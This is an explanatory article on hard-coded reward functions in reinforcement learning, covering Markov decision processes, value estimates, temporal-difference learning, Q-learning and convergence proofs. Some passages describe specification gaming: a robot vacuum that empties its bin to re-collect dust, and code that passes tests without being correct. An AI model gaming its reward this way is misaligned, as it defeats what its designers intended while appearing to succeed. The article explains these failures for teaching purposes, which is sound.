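# Hard-coded rewards in reinforcement learning: value estimates, convergence and misalignment

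## What is a hard-coded reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward over time. Developers have used this method to build programs that play board games, fly stratospheric balloons and control robots, and now also use it to train language models to solve mathematics problems and write code. The designers specify the task through the reward function, the rule that calculates the reward from what happened, rather than by giving the program a list of correct actions.

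A hard-coded reward function is an ordinary program written before training starts and left unchanged until training ends. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term reward specification for providing an agent with a reward function. He observes that many researchers never face this problem because most report results on established benchmarks that already include reward functions. In a real application, the choice of reward is a major factor in whether the project works.

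### The formal setting

In a robot vacuum cleaner, the agent is the control program. The state is the situation at one moment, which consists of the room the robot is in, its remaining charge and the location of the dust. An action is something the agent can do, such as sweep the current room or drive to the next. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It either specifies one action or gives each action a probability. After every action, the robot is in a new state and a reward program returns a number, which in this example is one point for each gram of dust that passes a sensor in the intake.

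A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of such a task. It has five parts:

- a set of states, *S*
- a set of actions, *A*
- a transition function, *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
- a reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), which gives the number that goes with that transition
- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay

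"Markov" means that what happens next may depend on the present state and action but on nothing earlier, so if the battery level affects how far the robot can drive, the state has to include it. The reward function can be separated from the rest of the decision process, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) has a separate symbol for a Markov decision process without one. The same robot in the same flat has a different task if the reward function is replaced.

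The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return. The return from step *t* onwards is the sum of all later rewards, each discounted by its delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) describes two purposes of the discount factor γ. It keeps the return finite in a task that never ends, provided that rewards are bounded, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at each step. An agent with γ = 0.95 then looks about 20 steps ahead, or 2 seconds if each step lasts 0.1 seconds.

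The choice of γ can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the hall holds 1 gram of dust, the kitchen holds 5, and the battery lets the robot sweep only one room. Sweeping the hall at once earns a return of 1. Driving to the kitchen earns nothing on the first step and 5 on the second, a return of 5γ. At γ = 0.9 this return is 4.5, so the kitchen is the better choice. When γ is below 0.2, the hall is better, even though the flat and the reward program are the same.

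### Three kinds of hard-coded reward

The reward function for a game is a short program, and the rules of the game determine what it should return. A chess agent can receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. An agent that plays a video game can receive the points it scores.

Robots usually need a formula over sensor readings. *BC-IRL* (2023), a paper about learning rewards from demonstrations, includes two hand-coded rewards for a task in which an agent has to navigate to a goal with an obstacle in the way. One pays out only on arrival. The other pays the reduction in straight-line distance to the goal at each step:

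$$r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t$$

where *d* is the distance. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so an agent that wanders in a circle gains nothing by it. The formula does have a cost: an agent that must back away from the goal to get round the obstacle loses reward while it does so. In the experiment the distance formula nonetheless trained a better policy than the reward learned from demonstrations. Under the arrival-only reward the agent failed to get closer to the goal, presumably because it so seldom arrived by chance that it had almost nothing to learn from. Both formulas express the same wish, and the difference in how well an agent could learn from them was very large.

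For language models, the most important kind of hard-coded reward function is a test of an answer or a piece of code. Developers call training on such tests reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its domains as symbolic checking of mathematics, unit tests for code (small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected one), proof checking, database lookup for factual questions, and wins and losses in games. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the rule-based checker for mathematics extracts the final answer from a marked box in the model's output and tests whether it is numerically equal to the reference answer, so the working above the box doesn't affect the result.

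The designer of a hard-coded reward function chooses its numbers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces the scheme from one replication of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering. The program gives +1 if the output has the right format and −1 if it does not. It adds +2 if the answer fully matches the reference, −1.5 if it does not fully match, and −2 if the answer is missing or the program cannot parse it. In total, a correct answer scores 3 in the right format and 1 in the wrong format, while a wrong answer in the right format scores −0.5. Because a wrong answer scores slightly higher than a missing one, the scheme encourages the model to guess.

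A language model can write the reward function instead of a person. In the approach that *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes as "reward as code", the model receives a description of the goal and some information about the environment, and writes a function that another agent trains on. Once training begins, this is a hard-coded reward like any other, though the fact that a model wrote it affects how carefully a person should read it.

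### Rewards learned from human judgements

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a program that computes the reward. Murphy gives an example from the video game Minecraft, where a single state, or even a single step from one state to the next, may not show whether an agent has managed to "shear the sheep to obtain wool". Researchers instead trained a model, on a large collection of videos paired with text, to score the last several frames against the description of the goal. It is even harder to write code that judges whether a chatbot's reply is helpful.

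The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a single score *r*, so that the preferred responses score higher. The standard training objective, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of the human choice:

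$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores predict an even split.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the classical procedure, in which developers train the reward model first and then use it to optimise the policy. They usually freeze the reward model during this optimisation. A frozen reward model is therefore also a fixed function from the agent's perspective, and most of what holds for value estimates under a hard-coded reward also holds under a frozen learned one.

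Hard-coded and learned rewards differ in where their errors come from and how easily people can find them. An engineer can read a reward program line by line, but in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) had to use interpretability techniques to find out what their learned rewards computed. They found that these rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment. A learned reward also inherits noise and disagreement from the people who supplied the judgements. Hard-coded checks have less of this noise, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that correct answers may be so rare at first that the agent hardly ever sees a positive reward, and that such checks usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

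*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, holds that when the check is the goal, there is no gap to exploit. This seems right for its example, drawing a box round an object in an image, because overlap with the correct box is more or less what the designers want. It is much less clear for code, where passing the tests is only evidence that the program works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts solutions that pass without being correct as the "only failure mode" of verifiable rewards, but that category can include many kinds of error.

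Hard-coded and learned rewards are now used together. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, a learned comparison model for tasks without a checkable answer, and a model to judge answers in science and mathematics. In its tests, the judging model beat a standard rule-based mathematics checker by 2.0% on average, so a rule-based program is not necessarily the more accurate grader. A single reward can also be partly hard-coded. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies rewards in which people write a list of criteria with fixed positive and negative weights, a model decides yes or no on each criterion, and a hard-coded formula combines the verdicts.

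### Two meanings of "true reward"

Researchers use "true reward" and "ground-truth reward" for two different things, and confusing them causes problems. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, the ground-truth reward is the task's own reward function. The researchers use it to generate artificial preferences, hide it while another function is learned, and then use it again to grade the result. It is true in the sense that it is the official scoring rule. When an agent trains on a rule of this sort, a better name for it is the written reward, meaning the reward function exactly as programmed, whatever its designers meant by it.

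The other meaning is the intended objective, which is what the designers wanted. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* separates the two by using a training verifier to supply the rewards and a more trusted "golden" verifier to grade the finished model. Both are substitutes for an oracle that nobody can build. According to the paper, agreement between the verifiers does not establish that either is correct. For the vacuum cleaner, the written reward is grams of dust past the sensor. The intended objective is a clean flat, presumably with the furniture intact and the cat unharmed, but the program doesn't mention the furniture or the cat.

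Even when designers know what they want, there may be no reward function over single transitions that expresses it. According to the reward hypothesis, which goes back to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. Murphy thinks whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal, and he points to work on when a preference between whole histories can be turned into rewards for single steps.

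### What a value estimate approximates

An agent that looked only at the next reward would sweep the hall and never visit the kitchen. To do better it needs to know how much reward will follow from each situation, and a value function is the answer to that question. The state value is the expected return when the agent starts in state *s* and follows policy π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

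The action value is the expected return when the agent first takes action *a* in state *s*, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows π from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,]$$

The optimal action value is the highest action value that any policy can achieve:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \max_{\pi} Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

An agent that knew *Q*\* would have no need to plan. In each state it could simply take the action with the largest *Q*\*.

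The vacuum cleaner now has one more choice when it reaches the kitchen. It can sweep for 5 points or return to its dock for 0 points, and either action ends the run. With γ = 0.9, we can compare the best policy with one that picks either option with equal probability at every choice.

| Action in the hall | Next reward | Action value, coin-toss policy | Optimal action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep the hall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
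| Drive to the kitchen | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

Under the coin-toss policy, the kitchen has a value of 2.5 on arrival, so driving there from the hall has a value of 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. The value of the hall is the average of its two action values, 1 and 2.25, or about 1.6. Driving to the kitchen has a different value under each policy because different behaviour follows it. Under both policies, it has a higher value than the other action even though its next reward is lower.

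These are all true values, meaning expected returns under the written reward and a given policy. A real agent seldom has them, so it uses value estimates, which it adjusts as rewards come in. The part of the agent that produces these estimates is called the critic. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls. The mistake is easy to make with language models because the same kind of network can predict either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as the statistical survey, shows the difference using a reward of 1 for each correct token (a word or a piece of one). If only the third of four tokens is wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 1. Without discounting, the value at each token is the sum of the rewards from that token onward, which gives 3, 2, 1, 1. A reward model learns to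 predict the rewards, and a critic learns to predict the values.

Every value is defined relative to a reward function, and the critic is trained only on the written one, so its estimates do not approximate the intended objective. The estimates differ from the true values under the written reward because of limited experience, the learning algorithm and the network that stores them. Better learning can narrow that gap. The gap between the written reward and the intended objective exists before training begins, and a more accurate critic will not close it.

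The two can even conflict. Suppose that the vacuum cleaner no longer has to stop after one room, and that it can empty its dust bin onto the floor. It could then sweep up the same 5 grams on every other step forever, for a return of 5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 26.3, whereas sweeping the kitchen as intended earns 5. A critic that estimated the return from this behaviour at 26.3 would be correct. Earning a high written reward in a way that defeats the intended objective is called specification gaming. Here it depends on good estimates, because a robot with a worse critic might never discover that emptying the bin increases its return, and would go on cleaning the flat.

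## How does an agent learn values from rewards that arrive many steps later?

A chess program that is rewarded only at the end of the game still has to work out how good its opening moves were. It cannot calculate this directly from the definition of value, because it would have to average over every possible continuation of the game. Most methods instead estimate a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. The agent can then pass information about a distant reward backwards, from each state to the one before.

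For example, an agent might move from state A to B to C, after which the episode (one run of the task) ends. It receives a reward of 1 on leaving C and 0 on the other two steps. With γ = 0.9, the true values of A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

### The Bellman equation

The return at one step contains the return at the next step. Every reward after the first has at least one factor of γ, and taking one such factor out of those terms leaves the return from the next step:

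$$G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The value of a state is the expected return from it, so we can take the expectation of both sides. This means averaging over the actions that the policy might pick and over the states that each action might lead to:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}=s']\big]$$

Because of the Markov property, the expected return from *s′* doesn't depend on how the agent got there. The last term is therefore just the value of *s′*, which gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

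$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

The value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. For B in the chain, this is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Sutton and Barto (2018) note in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, that the true value function is the only solution to this equation. Estimates that satisfy it in every state are therefore correct.

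The optimal action values obey a similar equation, in which the agent takes the best action in the next state instead of the one its policy would pick:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\big]$$

An agent that knew all the transition probabilities and rewards could solve these equations by computation alone. For a fixed policy, the equations are linear, with one unknown per state. For the optimal values, Murphy describes value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each estimate with the right-hand side of its equation. Each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.9 the error shrinks by at least a tenth. But a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't know the probability that its wheels will slip on the carpet, so it has to learn from the states and rewards it encounters.

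### Averaging complete returns

The most direct way to learn a value is to follow the policy to the end of the episode, add up the discounted rewards from each state onwards, and average the results over many episodes. Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation. After each episode, the agent updates every state it visited:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,G_t - V(s_t)\,]$$

The step size α is the fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the new return that each update closes. If α is 1 divided by the number of visits so far, the estimate is the plain average of the returns. In the chain, this average equals the true value after one episode. With α = 0.5 and estimates that start at 0, the first episode brings A, B and C to 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5, half their true values.

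Monte Carlo estimation needs no model of the environment. It is also unbiased, meaning that the returns equal the true value on average, but any single return can be far from that average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes this noise to adding up random rewards over the whole trajectory. If the reward on leaving C were 0 or 2 with equal probability, the true value of A would still be 0.81 and the other true values would also stay the same, but each return from A would be either 0 or 1.62.

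The agent also has to wait for the episode to end. Sutton and Barto give the example of a grid in which wind pushes the agent off course. Some policies never reach the goal there, so an agent following one would never get its first return.

### One-step temporal-difference learning

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, analysed a way to learn before the outcome is known. The agent takes one step, observes the reward and the next state, and uses its current estimate for that state in place of the rest of the return:

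$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

The TD error δ is the difference between the estimate before the step and the estimate one step later. The target, *r* + γ*V*(*s′*), comes from the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with one observed transition in place of the averages and an estimate in place of the true value. Using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping. The agent can compute this target at every time step without a model of the environment (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

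Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already used temporal-difference learning, but Sutton argued that researchers understood it poorly. He claimed that for most real-world prediction problems, it needs less memory and less peak computation than conventional methods and gives more accurate predictions. It saves memory because the agent can forget each transition as soon as it has made the update.

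In the chain, with α = 0.5, the first two updates of the first episode change nothing because the rewards and all the estimates are 0. When the agent leaves C, the TD error is 1, so the estimate for C rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the TD error on the step from B is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which raises B to 0.225, and C rises to 0.75. A stays at 0 because the estimate for B was still 0 when the agent left A. In the third episode, A rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.101, while B reaches 0.45 and C reaches 0.875.

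Value has moved back one state per episode. In *Q-Learning Lab*, a browser program that shows students the numbers in each update, Jueng (2026) describes this backward movement as the most common point of confusion in his classes. He mentions the question of why the value of a state two cells from the goal starts to rise only in the third episode, as A's did. By the same reasoning, a state 100 steps before C would stay at 0 for the first 100 episodes. A larger step size does not speed this up. In a similar three-state example that Murphy works through with α = 1, the values 1, 0.9 and 0.81 still appear one episode at a time.

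### Noise and bias

TD learning is clearly slower than Monte Carlo estimation on this chain, which has no randomness. The comparison changes when outcomes vary, because a one-step target depends on only one random reward and one random transition, making it much less noisy than a complete return. But the target also contains an estimate that may be wrong, which introduces bias. In the third episode, the target for A was 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.2, when the true value was 0.81. This bias shrinks as the estimates improve. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Sutton demonstrated the trade-off on a five-state random walk, where TD learning converged faster than Monte Carlo estimation and needed less data.

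Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction Using Control Variates*, find that this standard account is incomplete. If an agent began with exactly the right values, TD updates would add noise from the sampled rewards and transitions, and later updates would bootstrap from those noisy estimates. In a simplified setting where the agent collects the same number of fresh trajectories from every state in each round, they prove that the variance of TD estimates is, in the long run, no higher than that of Monte Carlo estimates.

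Part of the reason is that TD learning pools experience. If trajectories from one state lead to many different next states, and the agent has learned about those states from largely separate experience, averaging the value estimates of those states draws on far more trajectories than the agent collected from the first state. This gain disappears if every trajectory leads to the same next state. The three-state chain with a random final reward is therefore a worst case, in which TD learning can be as noisy as Monte Carlo estimation. The proof also assumes a table with a separate value for each state, so it does not show that a neural network would get the same benefit.

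Bista's list of practical pitfalls includes an error of each type: trusting Monte Carlo estimates too early, and forgetting that TD bootstraps. The first mistakes a few lucky episodes for evidence of a high value, and the second mistakes agreement between neighbouring estimates for evidence that they are correct. For example, after the first episode of the chain, the estimates for A and B agree at 0, but both are wrong.

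### n-step returns

An agent doesn't have to choose between one reward and all of them. It can add up the next *n* rewards and use its estimate for the state it has reached by then:

$$G_{t:t+n} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

The agent moves *V*(*s*<sub>t</sub>) towards this target as before, but has to wait *n* steps to do so. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes *n* = 1 as extreme bootstrapping and an infinite *n* as Monte Carlo estimation, with no bootstrapping.

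With *n* = 2, the target for B includes the reward received on leaving C, so B's estimate rises to 0.45 in the first episode. A's estimate starts to rise in the second episode instead of the third, because value now moves back two states per episode. With *n* = 3, every target in this short chain is a complete return. The table gives the estimates for A, B and C, in that order, with α = 0.5.

| Method | After 1 episode | After 2 episodes | After 3 episodes |
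|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.225, 0.75 | 0.101, 0.45, 0.875 |
| Two-step TD | 0, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.203, 0.675, 0.75 | 0.405, 0.788, 0.875 |
| Three-step TD (complete returns) | 0.405, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.608, 0.675, 0.75 | 0.709, 0.788, 0.875 |

One-step TD takes five episodes to bring A to 0.405, the value that complete returns give it after one.

A longer return also reduces the bias. Pan and Schölkopf cite an earlier analysis by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, in which the error carried over from old estimates is multiplied by γⁿ in each round. With γ = 0.9, that factor is 0.9 for one step and about 0.35 for ten. But ten rewards usually add more noise than one, so the best *n* depends on how random the task is and how wrong the current estimates are.

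The agent can also average returns of several lengths instead of choosing one. *SACn* (2025) reports that this further reduces the variance of the target. The best-known version, TD(λ), gives the *n*-step return a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, where λ is between 0 and 1. In an episode that ends, the complete return gets all the remaining weight. Setting λ = 0 gives one-step TD, and λ = 1 gives Monte Carlo estimation. With λ = 0.5, the complete return has a quarter of the weight in the target for A, so A's estimate rises to 0.101 in the first episode. One-step TD needed three episodes to reach that value.

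### Q-learning

The methods so far estimate the values of a given policy. To find a better policy, the agent has to compare actions. Suppose that in each state of the chain it can move on or quit, and quitting ends the episode with a reward of 0. The best policy is to always move on, and the optimal values of moving on from A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. To learn this, the agent has to try both actions. A common rule is to take a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value.

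The simplest extension of TD learning to actions is Sarsa, whose name comes from the five things it uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action.

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here *a′* is the action the agent actually takes next, so Sarsa learns the value of the agent's own behaviour, including its exploratory actions. If the agent chooses its action by coin toss in every state, moving on from A is worth only about 0.2, because the agent will probably quit before it reaches the reward. Moving on from B is worth 0.45.

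Q-learning replaces the action taken next with the best one according to the current estimates:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. According to Royal Holloway, University of London, the algorithm can in principle learn optimal control without modelling the transition probabilities or the expected rewards.

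Suppose the agent's estimate for moving on from C is 0.5. It moves from B to C and then quits as an experiment. The Sarsa target for moving on from B is 0, because quitting is worth nothing. The Q-learning target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because Q-learning uses the estimate for the best action available in C even when the agent takes another one. The experiment therefore doesn't lower Q-learning's estimate for moving on from B.

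Q-learning can learn the best policy from exploratory data because its update target doesn't depend on how the agent chooses actions. Once the agent has taken a particular action in a particular state, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the environment, so a transition from a random policy is as good a sample of the action's effects as one from an expert policy. For the next state, the target uses the maximum estimated value over all actions, regardless of which action the agent takes there. The policy that collects the data only determines which state-action pairs get updated, and it has to keep trying all of them. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, and as Murphy notes, the data can come from older versions of the policy or from the logs of a completely different system.

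Jueng tested this on a grid of 25 cells with a goal, two pits and two walls. The agent chose its action at random 30% of the time. After 50,000 episodes, its highest-valued action was optimal in 98.5% of the non-terminal states, averaged over ten runs. The mistakes were in states far from the start that the agent had rarely visited.

An agent that learns the values of the best policy may still perform badly while it is learning. Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning with Sarsa on a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each step gives a reward of −1 and falling off gives −100, and both agents explore with ε = 0.1. Q-learning finds the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, but its random actions sometimes make it fall off. Sarsa learns a longer path away from the edge and gets more reward during training. If ε falls gradually towards 0, both end up with the shortest path.

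Taking the maximum also biases value estimates upward. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the estimates are too high for some and too low for others, the largest estimate is above 0. In another example from Sutton and Barto, one action ends the episode with a reward of 0. The other leads to a state with many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. Q-learning at first strongly prefers the second action because some of those rewards happen to be high and it uses the largest of the resulting estimates.

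### Actor-critic methods

Q-learning has to find the action with the largest estimate at every step. This is easy when there are only a few actions, but a robot arm whose motors accept any torque within a range has infinitely many. Actor-critic methods store the policy separately, usually in its own neural network, so the agent can choose an action without searching through all of them. The policy is the actor. The critic learns state values, typically by TD learning, and its TD error also trains the actor:

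$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The symbol θ stands for the policy's parameters and β for its step size. Changing the parameters in the direction of the gradient, ∇, makes the chosen action more likely. The update makes that action more likely if the TD error δ is positive, meaning the step went better than the critic predicted, and less likely if δ is negative.

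In the chain with the option to quit, suppose the actor still tosses a coin and the critic has learned the true values for this behaviour, which are 0.5 for C and 0.225 for B. At B, δ is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.225 = 0.225 if the agent moves on and −0.225 if it quits. The next reward is 0 in both cases, but the actor learns to move on because the critic's estimate for C reflects the later reward.

If the critic is exact, δ averages to the action's advantage, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The true values change as the policy improves, so the critic has to keep learning. The basic method also needs fresh data from the current policy.

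The trade-off between noise and bias now affects the policy directly. Developers can replace the TD error with the complete return minus *V*(*s*). Subtracting *V*(*s*) reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update, so the update is right on average even when the critic is wrong. But it requires the whole episode and is noisier than the one-step version. With the one-step error, mistakes in the critic's estimate for the next state can push the policy in the wrong direction. Many methods use *n*-step returns as a compromise, and *SACn* lists Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (2016) among them. Some developers of language models don't use a critic.

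### Where planning agents use values

A trained actor can pick actions without consulting the critic, which matters only during training. A Q-learning agent reads its estimates each time it acts. A planning agent goes further and looks up the values of states that it has not yet reached. It needs a model that predicts what each action will do, and in the simplest case it looks one step ahead:

$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

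The agent can also simulate several steps and add the predicted rewards to the estimated value of the state where the simulation stops. The calculation is the same as for an *n*-step return, but the rewards are simulated and the agent uses the result to choose its next action.

Suppose the agent has completed one episode of one-step TD learning on the chain, so its estimates for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 0.5. Looking one step ahead from A, it scores both moving on and quitting at 0, so it has no reason to prefer either. Looking two steps ahead, it scores moving on at 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405. The agent can therefore use the estimate at C to choose an action at A before TD learning has carried that value back to A.

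*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the usual design of game-playing programs as a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, combined with an evaluation function, which scores each position. Alan Turing proposed this design for chess in a 1952 paper, and IBM's Deep Blue used it to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, combined deep reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo Tree Search, which samples possible continuations instead of examining them all.

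Looking further ahead reduces the weight of the value estimate, since the planner multiplies it by γⁿ. But the planner also chooses the line of play with the highest total, and when it compares thousands of lines, it may choose one because the estimate at the end is too high. The maximum in Q-learning tends to select overestimates in the same way.

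## When do value estimates converge to the true values?

An agent's value estimates can converge to the true values if it stores a separate estimate for each pair of state and action, shrinks its updates at the right rate, and keeps trying every action in every state. The guarantees are weaker when states share parameters, and very weak for Q-learning.

### Why repeated sweeps converge

Researchers write one sweep of value iteration as an operator *T*, the Bellman optimality operator, which turns one table of estimates *q* into another:

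$$(Tq)(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a')\big]$$

Suppose two tables, *q* and *q′*, differ by at most *d* in any entry. In every next state, the largest estimates in the two tables then also differ by at most *d*. Averaging over next states cannot increase the difference, the rewards cancel because they are the same in both tables, and γ multiplies what remains. After one sweep the tables therefore differ by at most γ*d*:

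$$\max_{s,a} |Tq - Tq'| \le \gamma \max_{s,a} |q - q'|$$

An operator that shrinks distances in this way is called a contraction. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) proves the same inequality for continuous states and actions, then applies Banach's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that exactly one table stays the same after a sweep. If two tables did, the distance *d* between them would have to satisfy *d* ≤ γ*d*, which is only possible if *d* is 0.

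The table that a sweep leaves unchanged is *Q*\*, so each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less. Cutting that error a hundredfold takes at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

In the three-state chain from A to B to C, with estimates that start at 0 and γ = 0.9, the largest error is initially 1. It falls to 0.9 after one sweep and 0.81 after two. The third sweep reduces it to 0 because the episode is only three steps long. In a task that never ends, the error usually keeps shrinking without reaching 0.

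The change in each sweep limits how large the error can be, even when the true values are unknown. If a sweep changes no estimate by more than *c*, the largest error before that sweep was at most *c* / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, estimates that move by only 0.01 may still be wrong by 1, so a table that has almost stopped changing may not be close to correct.

### How fast the step size should shrink

Sampled transitions add noise to each update. Suppose that leaving C gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the true value of C is 1. With a constant step size of 0.5, every update moves the estimate halfway to 0 or halfway to 2, so the estimate never converges. Its long-run standard deviation is about 0.58. A constant step size of 0.1 reduces this to 0.23 but does not eliminate the fluctuations.

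The agent therefore has to shrink its step size, but not too quickly. Suppose leaving C always gives a reward of 1 and the agent uses step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. An estimate that starts at 0 then rises towards 0.5 instead of 1, even though every target is correct. These step sizes add up to a finite number, which limits how far the estimate can move.

The usual conditions on the step sizes rule out both problems. They are named after Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, who founded the theory of such noisy updates in 1951:

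$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$$

The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the agent can correct any initial error, however large. Their squares must have a finite sum, which limits the total noise. A step size of 1/*n*<sup>η</sup> on the *n*th update satisfies both conditions if 1/2 < η ≤ 1.

The condition on the squares is sufficient but not necessary. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the average squared error falls to 0 for any η between 0 and 1, including steps such as 1/√*n* whose squares add up to infinity. Their stronger result, which holds with probability 1 for each run, still requires η above 1/2. Caio Lauand and Sean Meyn had already obtained average-error results for the wider range in 2024. The squares condition seems to come mostly from a common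 method of proof, although a constant step size does leave noise in the estimates.

### Why the agent has to keep trying everything

Suppose the agent in the chain again has the option to quit. All its estimates start at 0, it never explores, and it breaks ties by quitting. Every episode then ends at A, so the agent's estimate for moving on from A stays at 0, although the true value is 0.81. The TD error is 0 in every episode, so changing the step size doesn't help, and the mistake can't be detected from the training data.

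The convergence theorems require the agent to visit every state-action pair infinitely often. Even this may not be enough if the step size shrinks with the total number of time steps. Suppose the step size at time *t* is 1/*t* and the agent tries some action only at times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It tries the action infinitely often, but the step sizes for those updates add up to only 1. Even if every update used the true value as its target, about 29% of the initial error would remain.

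An agent can avoid this by basing each pair's step size on the number of times it has visited that pair. Early proofs used these counts. According to Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, practitioners rarely use them, and a proof without them has to show that the agent visits every pair often enough for that pair's step sizes to sum to infinity.

### The convergence theorems for tables

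Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning with a table converges to the optimal action values with probability 1. Tommi Jaakkola, Michael Jordan and Satinder Singh (1993) and John Tsitsiklis (1994) then connected the algorithm to stochastic approximation, the general theory of noisy updates that Robbins and Monro began. These early theorems hold for any data-collection policy that keeps visiting every state-action pair. They use visit counters and don't give a rate of convergence.

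Zhang's theorems of November 2025 are the first machine-checked proofs that Q-learning and linear TD learning converge on data from a single run, in which each transition starts where the last one ended. He wrote them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem for Q-learning makes these assumptions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, the reward is a fixed function of the state and action, and γ is below 1.
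- The agent follows one fixed policy throughout.
- The sequence of state-action pairs is irreducible, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any pair to any other, and aperiodic, meaning that its returns to a pair are not tied to multiples of some number of steps greater than 1.
- The step size at time *t* is 1/(*t* + 2)<sup>ν</sup> for every pair, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1.

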